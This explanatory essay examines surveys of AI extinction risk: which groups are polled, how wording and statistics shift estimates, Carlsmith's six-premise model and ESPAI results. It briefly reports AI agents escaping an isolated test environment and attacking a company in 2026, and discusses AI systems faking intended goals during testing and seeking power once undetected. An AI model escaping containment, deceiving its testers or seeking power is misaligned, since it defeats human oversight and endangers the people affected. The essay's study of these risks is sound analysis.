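# Who should be surveyed about AI extinction risk, and how the choice of respondents changes the estimate

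## The dispute and the terms it uses

In a survey on AI extinction risk, researchers ask people for the probability that artificial intelligence will kill every human or leave humanity permanently without power over its own future. Neither has ever happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past frequencies, and researchers collect judgments instead. Academics, research institutes and newspapers have run such surveys since 2008. Respondents have included machine learning researchers, AI safety specialists, philosophers, company staff, trained forecasters and members of the public. These groups give different answers, and people have long disagreed about whose answer deserves the most weight.

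Recent median estimates from different groups range from about 2% to about 25%, though the questions were not identical. Opinion can vary as widely within one group. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in which a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. One of his readers objected that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, since both are far too high. That seems right for someone deciding whether to act at all, but it is less helpful for deciding how much money or delay the risk justifies.

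### The 2021 exchange

In 2021 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised a new survey of AI safety and governance researchers in a post called *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. In the comments, one reader proposed sending the next survey to data scientists who use AI on real tasks, rather than to philosophers or members of AI safety committees.

A second reader expected the data scientists to give far worse estimates. This reader wrote that today's systems have nothing in common with those that might become dangerous, so it would be better to ask the people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a human can. The reader also argued that most fields ignore safety until a few catastrophes have happened. For example, nobody in 1970 would have gone to an average software developer for a sound opinion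 on computer viruses. The reader added that people badly underestimate the harm their own work does to others, and concluded that philosophers of AI have better expertise and incentives that bias them less.

Another reader pointed out that earlier surveys had already covered technical AI researchers. The first reader replied that researchers were also the wrong people to ask, and that they had proposed surveying people who build commercial products such as machine translation, self-driving cars or systems that detect trespassers. In this reader's experience, people in those jobs mostly worry that the software barely works and that somebody will rely on it anyway. An AI researcher in the thread agreed about the software but thought this was irrelevant because the concern is about future systems.

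The survey behind all this had a narrower purpose than the argument suggests. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The three asked them to suppose that AI had already brought about an existential catastrophe, and then to divide the probability among five explanations and a sixth option, "other". The five were:

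- a single hostile superintelligence that takes over quickly
- many AI systems that have learned to seek influence, and that fail catastrophically once they are capable enough
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals at the expense of what people care about
- a war between humans that AI made worse
- deliberate misuse

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents had low confidence in these estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and colleagues had told them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

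Only people who know the scenarios can sort them, so specialists were a reasonable choice for that task. They are a more doubtful choice for estimating how likely the catastrophe is, because many of them took up the work believing that the danger was serious. The first reader's complaint therefore applies mainly to using specialists for that estimate.

### The claims, and how to test them

A researcher could check each claim in the exchange, though some checks would take years.

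- Experience with deployed systems teaches people something about the risk. If so, data scientists and engineers should do better than other groups at forecasting what AI systems will manage over the next year or two, and anyone can score those forecasts when they fall due.
- Today's systems have nothing in common with the dangerous ones. If so, any advantage that engineers have on next year's products should vanish when the question concerns much more capable systems.
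- Fields ignore safety until disasters happen. Historians could compare what software developers or chemists expected before the first serious accidents with what informed outsiders expected at the time.
- People underestimate the harm that their own work does. A survey could compare employees with equally knowledgeable people who have no stake, or ask the same people before they take a job and after they leave it.
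- Philosophers know more and have less to gain from a wrong answer. These are two claims. A test of knowledge, or a forecasting record, bears on the first. For the second, one would have to find out who pays the philosophers and what a low estimate would do to their careers.

The fourth test has to apply to safety researchers as well as engineers. A safety researcher's job depends on the risk being large enough to work on, and an engineer's job is more comfortable if the risk is small.

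None of these tests scores an extinction estimate itself. No one would be left to score the estimates after an extinction, and survival would be consistent with both a 1% and a 20% estimate. All the evidence about who judges this risk well is therefore indirect, drawn from shorter-range forecasts or from what is known about the respondents.

The claim that today's systems have nothing in common with dangerous ones is also weaker than it was. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. An attack on one company is far from extinction, but an engineer who works with agents in 2026 works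 with systems closer to the ones people worry about than a data scientist did in 2021.

### The groups

"AI expert" covers several populations, and the two readers were partly talking about different ones. *Published AI researchers* have published papers in leading AI conferences and journals, on any topic. *Applied practitioners* are engineers and data scientists who build or run AI systems in use, and many of them never publish. They are also hard to find because, as another reader in the 2021 thread remarked, most people who call themselves data scientists run regressions on databases, and job titles do not show who does more advanced work.

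*AI safety researchers* are people whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI. This group includes the respondents to Clarke and colleagues' survey, including those who study policy. *Philosophers* work in academic philosophy, and only some of them write about AI. *Superforecasters* are people whom organisers have selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, and few have any special background in AI.

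The categories overlap. A safety researcher with a paper at a large machine learning conference is also a published AI researcher. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher, and his book *Superintelligence* did much to start the study of AI risk. This complicates the second reader's case for philosophers, because a philosopher who chose to work on AI risk may have done so for the same reason as a safety researcher. This is *selection into the field*, the tendency of people to enter a line of work because of what they already believe. It can raise or lower a group's average estimate before its members learn anything on the job.

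### The outcomes

Most surveys of AI researchers ask about *extinction or severe disempowerment*. The usual wording comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. Its question, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces it, concerns AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could answer 30% because they think humans might survive but permanently lose power, while putting the chance of extinction near zero. An ESPAI figure is therefore only an upper limit on respondents' estimates of extinction alone, and headlines often leave out disempowerment.

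An *AI catastrophe* is a lesser outcome than extinction, and its threshold varies widely. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked about the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts about over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* A reporter can accurately call either outcome a "catastrophe", even though the second threshold is about 800 times lower in deaths and can be met by financial losses alone.

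"Existential catastrophe" is looser still. The definition in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* covers any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including cases where humanity survives but falls drastically short of its potential. One reader noticed that if nobody builds AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war then ends civilisation, the definition counts this as a catastrophe due to AI, provided a well-behaved AGI would have prevented it. The survey's organisers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases and conceded that the instructions should have made this clear. The shorthand "p(doom)", for probability of doom, has no fixed meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can stand for existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

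A survey question must also specify a time period and an assumption about what people do in the meantime. Alexander's post gives estimates from the full results of the 2020 survey, which were not public at the time. The median chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10% overall, about 5% for the next fifty years alone, and about 25% without a directed effort at prevention. Changing the question therefore moved the estimates from one group of specialists across most of the range that separates the groups from each other.

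### Reading the numbers

Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The *median* is the middle answer, 5%. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 19.6%. If the most worried person's answer drops from 80% to 20%, the mean falls to 7.6% and the median stays at 5%. A few very high answers can therefore raise the mean a lot with little effect on the median. Real surveys show the same pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that in 2023 the ESPAI question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist could quote either figure as what AI researchers think.

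A third kind of number is the share of respondents whose answers meet a given threshold. In the example, two of the five gave 10% or more, so the share is 40%. A share is easy to confuse with a probability. Alexander's post says that 5% of the experts in the 2016 ESPAI predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which its lead researcher wrote to answer critics of the survey, 5% was the median probability. That would mean half of the respondents saw at least a 5% chance of such an outcome, whereas Alexander's version describes a small alarmed minority.

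The *sampling frame* is the list of people invited to a survey, and the *response rate* is the fraction who reply. The frame for the 2024 ESPAI was 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and 2,052 people (about 10%) replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The 2020 survey of safety researchers had a response rate of 56%, but its frame was 135 people who already worked on the subject. A high response rate does not make up for a frame that excludes the people whose views the survey is meant to measure.

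*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who reply to a survey hold different opinions from those who do not. Alexander's post mentions the worry that the least speculative people think the subject silly and ignore the invitation. Others reply but decline to give a number. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, some answered that far too little is known for an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A median cannot include such answers, though they may be carefully considered.

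A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused only by a question's wording or format. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the way ESPAI asks about extinction biases the replies. AI Impacts accepts that answers in general are sensitive to framing, and for several topics it randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question to measure the effect.

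Surveys of different groups often also word the question differently. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard adapted the ESPAI question for their audience, whose median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several possible explanations: the audience had chosen to come, the populations differed, the new question included the word "unimpeded", the audience picked ranges while the researchers typed numbers, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The two medians alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

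### Who has been asked since 2008

In 2008 the organisers of an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks asked attendees about extinction by 2100, according to a reader's comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts ran the first ESPAI in 2016, among authors at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML.

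Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed safety specialists next, in August 2020, and Rob Bensinger did the same in early 2021, with 44 respondents. In 2022 AI Impacts repeated ESPAI, and the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. ESPAI grew to six publication venues and 2,778 respondents in 2023. AI Impacts ran it again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the meantime, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) had surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them an open question about their main concern.

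In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put its catastrophe question to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly. That September the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found them through its own contacts and, as SMARTmania reports, does not claim that they are representative. The newest respondents are language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the ESPAI question to 241 models from 33 developers.

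## What a respondent would need to know

To estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, a respondent has to judge what engineers will be able to build, what companies will choose to sell, how governments will react to accidents, and whether people could regain control after losing it. Few people know much about more than one or two of these subjects. Most surveys still ask for a single number, so respondents guess about the rest, and readers can't tell which parts were guesses.

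### Six premises and their product

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one version of the question into six premises and gives each a probability. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate how likely it was that AI systems with faulty goals would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He numbered the premises but didn't name them, so the names in the first column are shorthand.

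| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
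| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
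| Value | That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can realistically be | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of the six probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, and the same rule extends to six. Multiplying the six probabilities therefore gives the chance that all the premises are true, about 5%.

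Respondents can easily forget that the damage premise is conditional. It assumes that companies badly want these systems, and that dangerous ones that look fine are much easier to build than safe ones. Carlsmith thought these assumptions made a trillion dollars of damage much more likely, so he put the probability at 65%. Someone picturing today's AI systems might put it at 20%, which would lower the product of the premises' probabilities to 1.6%.

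He didn't put much weight on the exact figures. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he entered low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen above 10%.

The product also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Less capable systems might seek power, or somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. The main ESPAI question covers "AI advances" in general, so its respondents have to include all of these cases.

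To turn the 5% into a probability of extinction, a respondent would also have to estimate how likely it is that everyone dies if humanity permanently loses power. For ESPAI's broader outcome, a respondent needs only the first five premises, which together give 5.4% on Carlsmith's figures, and does not need the value premise.

Splitting the question into premises may bias the answer. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the premises frame the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when one could equally ask what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The risk estimate tends to be low when the premises list things that must all go wrong, and would tend to be high if they listed things that must all go right. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and versions worded in terms of things going well, and got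 about the same risk each time. He admitted that this was weak evidence, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A survey could test the effect better by randomly giving some respondents the premises and others the single question.

### Who knows about which premise

Published AI researchers and AI company staff are best qualified to judge feasibility, because they know how quickly systems have improved and what limits them now. That knowledge is less useful for forecasting 2070 than next year. Applied practitioners can report how systems perform outside the laboratory, which is often worse than test results suggest. Philosophers can help define "planning" but have no special insight into when machines will do it well.

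The data scientists whom a reader wanted to survey in 2021 would be most useful on incentives. Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that businesses might get what they want from collections of specialised programs that never plan as a whole. Unlike most safety researchers, people who build translation or fraud-detection products have seen which customers want a system that acts on its own and which want a tool.

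Alignment difficulty is closest to the daily work of AI safety researchers. They study whether training a system on its visible behaviour gives it the goals its makers intended, and whether a system could pass its tests by pretending to have those goals. A published AI researcher who works on image recognition may never have studied either question. But the premise also requires that faulty systems look attractive to deploy. That depends on testing before release, legal liability and competition, which engineers and managers know more about.

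A survey could split this premise further. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a separate precondition that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for this knowledge in existing models, so they may be able to check respondents' answers within a few years.

The damage premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first, so much depends on how companies and governments respond to them. Regulators, insurers, accident investigators and the company staff who decide on releases know about such responses. Carlsmith was also pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a comparison. Machine learning researchers have no particular advantage in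 judging whether he was right.

No group that surveys usually invite has expertise in every part of the disempowerment premise. The premise depends on how well armies, power grids, banks and governments would withstand a capable opponent, and on whether people could use other AI systems to defend themselves. Military planners and cybersecurity specialists each know part of the answer. Safety researchers have probably thought about the whole scenario longest, but they have had no real event to check their predictions against.

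If any group has expertise on the value premise, it is moral philosophers. A person could accept that humans will lose power and still think that AI systems would create a good future. Carlsmith disagreed, though he said he hadn't thought about this premise very much. Superforecasters have no special knowledge of any of the six premises. The case for asking them is that they may be better at weighing other people's knowledge, and their record on AI questions can be used to test that.

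### How far one gap moves the answer

Suppose two respondents accept Carlsmith's figures for five of his six premises but disagree about the sixth, alignment difficulty. An engineer who thinks ordinary testing will catch most problems puts it at 10%, and a safety researcher who thinks testing will fail puts it at 90%. Multiplying the six figures gives 1.3% for the engineer and 11.6% for the safety researcher, about nine times as high.

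Some gaps matter less. If someone in 2026 considers feasibility nearly certain and raises it from 65% to 95%, the product rises only from 5.1% to 7.5%. Complete certainty about the value premise alone would raise it to 5.4%. The lowest estimates have the most room to rise, and these are alignment difficulty and disempowerment, at 40% each. With both at 10% the product is 0.3%, and with both at 80% it is 21%.

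That is enough to explain most of the gap between the groups' published medians. So a survey of published AI researchers could reach people who know a great deal about feasibility and still get an answer that depends mainly on their opinions about the two other premises. Asking about each premise separately would at least show where respondents disagree.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

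Whether knowing a subject makes people good at putting probabilities on it depends on the subject, though the discussion so far has assumed that it does. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when professional intuition is reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. The two psychologists expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

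They concluded that the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and that the person needs long practice in it with fast, clear feedback. Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise distinguish expertise, which comes from experience and training, from intelligence, meaning pure reasoning ability. This counts against relying on philosophers' skill in argument for anything beyond the value premise.

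The same person can be an expert at one task and not at a neighbouring one. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting rain than hail. Professionals often get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones, and their confidence in the first carries over to the second. An AI engineer finds out within days whether a new model works. The same engineer gets no comparable feedback on their opinion about disempowerment, but may feel just as sure of it. Kahneman and Klein say confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because people can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions come from skill.

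Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid, and was often right. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them. Carlsmith points out that an AI system with faulty long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, for as long as seizing power wasn't worth the risk of detection. During those years, its engineers would see the same reassuring behavior they would see from a safe system.

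The best-known evidence on political forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' long-range forecasts of political and economic events. After fifteen years, it was clear that the experts had predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment and call the task "simply impossible". That claim is slightly stronger than the result supports, since Tetlock showed only that expertise didn't help. The damage and disempowerment premises depend heavily on politics decades ahead, so the result is a reason to doubt that specialists in government would judge them much better than anyone else.

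Reputation doesn't solve the problem either. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do on factual questions about their field. People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their peers' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), but the correlation between peer ratings and accuracy was weak in every workshop and never statistically significant.

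The workshops don't rule out a modest relationship between status and accuracy. They had between 13 and 25 participants, too few to detect one, and after discussion the better-regarded people did somewhat better in four of the six. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, about the management of the Great Barrier Reef, found that title, age and type of employer made no clear difference among 76 participants. But those who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched more closely how often they were right. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

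Their test questions had answers that the organisers could look up, but forecasts of extinction cannot be checked this way. In the Financial Times in September 2026, the columnist Tim Harford described a partial substitute, a new project that Tetlock has joined. It collects forecasts of AI disasters of many sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, so that forecasters can be scored on the smaller ones. A good record on these would suggest some skill at judging the damage premise, but it would be much weaker evidence of skill at judging disempowerment, which depends on whether damage that large keeps growing.

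### Whether anyone is an expert on extinction

Some critics conclude that no group's estimate should be given weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. They reissued the essay in 2026, adding that newer estimates were no more rigorous.

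One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution don't show whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. Another way is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics to work out what size would be catastrophic. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government. The remaining option is personal judgement, which a sceptic has no reason to accept from someone without a track record.

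Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that no track record could help. Someone who is excellent at predicting elections doesn't become believable on alien landings, because the two have too little in common. Ordinary scoring also barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. The second forecaster's flaw affects only one event in a hundred and barely changes the score each time, so it is hard to distinguish from luck.

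The figure of a hundred million questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different ones. If they answer the same questions, luck affects both alike, and roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Even 1,000 is a lot of questions about rare disasters. But many disagreements between groups are over larger probabilities, where scoring is much less of a problem than it is for telling 1% from one in a million. If a type of event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who keeps saying 25% will fall visibly behind within a few dozen questions. The comparison with alien landings is harder to answer, because no number of questions about other events can prove that skill carries over to forecasting AI extinction.

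Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that nobody can present an extinction estimate as the output of a tested method, but not that the risk is low. One reader of their essay noticed that they also call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their answer rests partly on a political principle rather than a finding about forecasting: a state that limits people's freedom has to justify its reasons to those who disagree, so the burden falls on whoever wants the restrictions.

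Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, answers this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. She concedes much of it, agreeing that the forecasts are rough and that experts disagree so widely that each forecast must be fairly inaccurate on average. She would rather people responded with urgent, dedicated analysis than acted on the exact figures. But she gives two reasons for collecting the forecasts anyway.

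People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be reassuring if it were true. A survey of researchers can refute that claim even if all their estimates are wrong, because the claim is about what they believe. Such a survey seems to me clearly suited to this use, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to it.

 It doesn't show that the worried researchers are right.

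Grace's second reason is that governments can't avoid guessing. Rushing a technology and regulating it carefully are both bets on how large the benefits and harms will be, and she thinks the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She is right that governments are still betting if they refuse to name a number. Whether AI researchers are better informed depends on the premise. They know more about feasibility, but a survey on whether governments would contain a trillion-dollar accident might only replace one official's guess with those of 2,000 researchers who know less about government than the official does.

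## Surveying published AI researchers

The largest surveys on AI extinction risk have gone to published AI researchers. The case for asking them starts with technical feasibility, the premise they know most about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) argues that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses about its future. Some of these guesses can be checked, such as the researchers' 2023 forecast that there was at least an even chance an AI system could build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028.

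Surveys of published researchers are also easier to repeat, because leading conferences publish their authors' names and another team can rebuild the invitation list. When an organiser picks "leading experts" by hand, readers have to trust the organiser's judgment. The list is also long enough to allow a large sample, which makes the results more precise. If 1,489 people answer a question and about half of them give a probability of 10% or more, the margin of error on that share is about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. With 75 respondents, as in the 2020 survey of safety researchers, it would be about 11 points. But a large sample doesn't correct for asking the wrong people, or for bias in who replies.

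The main objection is that these researchers know less about the other premises. A conference paper shows only that reviewers thought well of one piece of technical work, which may be about compressing models or recognising objects in video. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that affect AI. Respondents in 2023 had also spent a median of only five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest.

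### How ESPAI works

AI Impacts draws its respondents from researchers who published at certain venues in a recent year. In 2023 it expanded the list from NeurIPS and ICML to include the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the list still leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics.

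The organisers individually email every author whose address they can find. AI Impacts keeps the invitation vague. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The organisers announce the survey in advance, send many reminders and pay respondents about $50 each for roughly 15 minutes of their time. Before sending the survey out, they have test respondents think aloud as they answer, to check whether people understand the questions as intended.

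No respondent answers the whole questionnaire. AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets it cover more subjects and try several wordings of the same question. Because respondents get a wording at random, a large difference between the answers must come from the wording rather than from differences between the groups.

Extinction comes up twice. Every respondent divides 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. At the end of the survey, each respondent also gets one of three more direct questions:

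- The *general question* begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" and then names the outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The *100-year question* names the same outcome but counts it only if it happens within the next hundred years.
- The *control question* also names the same outcome, but asks about one cause, the inability of humans to control advanced AI systems.

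*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about half of the 2023 sample, 1,321 people, answered the general question. The rest were asked one of the other two. At least 95% of respondents answered each of the two types of question, but some critics saw how few had answered a particular version and wrongly concluded that most had skipped the subject.

### Results from 2016 to 2024

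The table combines figures from AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues, and Portfolio. The last two columns give the years by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks and all occupations, respectively.

| Round | Respondents analysed | Median for extinction or severe disempowerment | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) | 2061 | about a century away |
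| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 median comes from the question with five outcomes, so it is only roughly comparable with the later ones. The median researcher that year gave 20% to an extremely good outcome and 25% to one that was good on balance, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, was probably wrong. So the 5% median did not depend on most researchers accepting the best-known argument for the danger at the time.

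The later rounds show the same mixture of hope and worry. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Among the pessimists, 59% put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 5% or more. Headlines that sort researchers into "doomers" and optimists obscure how many of them think both extremes are possible.

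The latest AI Impacts round, from December 2024, had over a thousand fewer respondents than the 2023 round, although AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. On the general question, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts also combined 1,489 people's answers to the three direct questions, which gave a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more.

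The median had doubled in a year, but the mean for the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. This is probably because people choose round numbers. Suppose everyone answers 1%, 5%, 10% or 25%. If the share answering 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%, the median doubles from 5% to 10%. In 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10% already ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. Researchers probably did become more worried in 2024, but by much less than the medians suggest.

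Comparing the rounds also assumes that each reached the same kind of people. AI Impacts removed 472 of the 2,052 people who replied in 2024, nearly a quarter, because it had invited them by mistake. The names of conference authors are public, but finding the right address for each name is evidently hard. If similar mistakes went unnoticed in earlier rounds, some of the change between rounds could come from removing the people invited by mistake.

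The other answers from 2024 give little support to a single policy. When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace than today's, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more on safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it.

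Respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The share choosing "substantial" or "extreme" was 83% for false information such as deepfakes, 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. The last figure seems low given that 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, a risk that would seem to deserve substantial concern. The difference may partly arise because the question behind the 51% figure has no deadline, and because AI could cause disaster without having badly set goals. Some respondents may also have typed 10% without meaning anything as strong as one chance in ten.

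### Workplace and prior thought

Surveys of published AI researchers include both university staff and company researchers, whose opinions might differ. In 2023 AI Impacts compared the two groups and found that both had medians of at least 5% on the extinction questions. It made the comparison to check whether people were replying because they recognised the organisers, which it thought more likely in industry than in academia. The comparison works for that purpose but is weaker evidence on whether workplace affects opinion, because both medians would be "at least 5%" even if they were 5% in universities and 10% in companies.

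Where respondents had studied made a clearer difference. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia had higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, and expected machines to be able to do all tasks about 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A survey that recruited mainly from American and European conferences could therefore get a lower estimate, even from people with similar publication records.

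AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with five options from "very little" (for example, not remembering ever having thought about it) to "a great deal" (for example, having a particular interest in it). Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

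AI Impacts concludes from this that people with a strong prior concern about AI did not produce the 5% median. That conclusion is sound, because the median would have been the same if everyone who had thought about the subject at least moderately had not responded.

It is less clear whether the agreement makes the estimate more believable. It could mean that people with technical training reach a similar judgement whether or not they have read the arguments, or that people say 5% when something sounds unlikely and they don't want to rule it out. AI Impacts discusses a version of the second possibility, that respondents who rarely use probabilities may say 5% when they mean something more like 0.01%. The comparison can't settle this, partly because the whole sample includes the people who had thought little about the question, so its median could stay at 5% even if those who had thought a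 lot gave quite different answers.

A survey organiser could learn more by directly comparing people who had thought very little about AI with those who had thought a great deal about it, and by publishing the full spread of answers as well as the medians. The survey could also ask about a disaster whose probability scientists can estimate, such as an asteroid impact that kills everyone within a century. If the people who had thought little about AI also put the probability of that impact at 5%, their answers about AI would deserve little weight as probabilities.

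Until someone runs such tests, a 5% estimate from people who can't remember thinking about the subject is best read as a first impression, even if they know a lot about neural networks.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts asks researchers in two ways when AI will match humans, which makes it possible to test how coherent their forecasts are. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labour* is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

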